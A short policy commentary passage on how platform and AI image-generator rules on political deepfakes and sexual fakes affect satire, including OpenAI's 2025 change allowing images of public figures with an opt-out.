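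The complaint that these rules suppress satire is now much weaker for political material on Meta, where a misleading clip that breaks no other rule risks a label instead of removal. Sexual fakes need a stricter rule, because a label doesn't undo the harm and satire seldom depends on showing its target undressed. The complaint is strongest against AI generators. A satirist whose video YouTube removes can post it elsewhere, but a generator that refuses a politician's name prevents the satirist from making the joke with that tool. In March 2025 OpenAI began to let ChatGPT users make pictures of adult public figures, and allowed those figures to opt out. The change made much of this satire possible again, but the opt-out also lets a politician who dislikes being mocked block the pictures.
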